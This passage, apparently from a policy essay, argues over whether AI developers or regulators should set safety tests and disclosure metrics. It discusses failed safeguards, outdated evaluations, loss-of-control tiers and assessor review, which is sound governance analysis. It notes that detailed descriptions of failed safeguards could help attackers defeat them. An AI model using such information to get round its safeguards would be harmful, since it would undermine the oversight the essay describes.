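A developer's staff can see which tests have become too easy and where a safeguard has failed, often months before an outsider could. If a regulator had written a list of required tests in 2025, models might now get perfect scores on several of them. Nobody outside Anthropic would have thought to ask about most of the lapses in its August report. These are reasons to let companies add measures, but not to let them remove measures without saying so.

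The science is also unsettled. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control may be wrong, and a law that fixed them for ten years could make every developer work toward a bad standard. Berg, Jay and colleagues made a similar argument against requiring a single method for sustainability ratings. But the uncertainty is mostly about how dangerous a given capability is. Counting how many models a company used before testing them doesn't require a better theory of misalignment, so regulators could define that figure now and leave the risk rating to the companies.

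AI developers have stronger reasons for confidentiality than companies in most industries. A full description of a failed safeguard could help someone defeat it, and details of research methods could help a rival move faster. Publishing totals is much less risky. Reporting that three of 12 safeguards failed external testing would give an attacker almost no help, particularly if the company has fixed them. Where even a total would reveal too much, the company can show the evidence to an assessor and publish the assessor's conclusion. METR's experience suggests that this works tolerably well when the assessor can also disclose what the company removed.

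An underrated argument for letting companies choose their own measures is that it draws the board's attention to the risk. Directors who choose a measure have to discuss what they are trying to prevent, and managers then expect questions about the number. At Texas City, managers closed fewer process safety actions after BP took them out of the bonus formula. If the state imposes a measure, a company may hand it straight to its legal department. Under OpenAI's binding framework, legal staff are in charge of the process for updates, and the company keeps that framework separate from the document it calls its foundation.

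Attention won't help if the board chooses measures that are bound to make the company look good. The six measures in the specimen would serve the board better than a count of research papers because the company could do badly on them.
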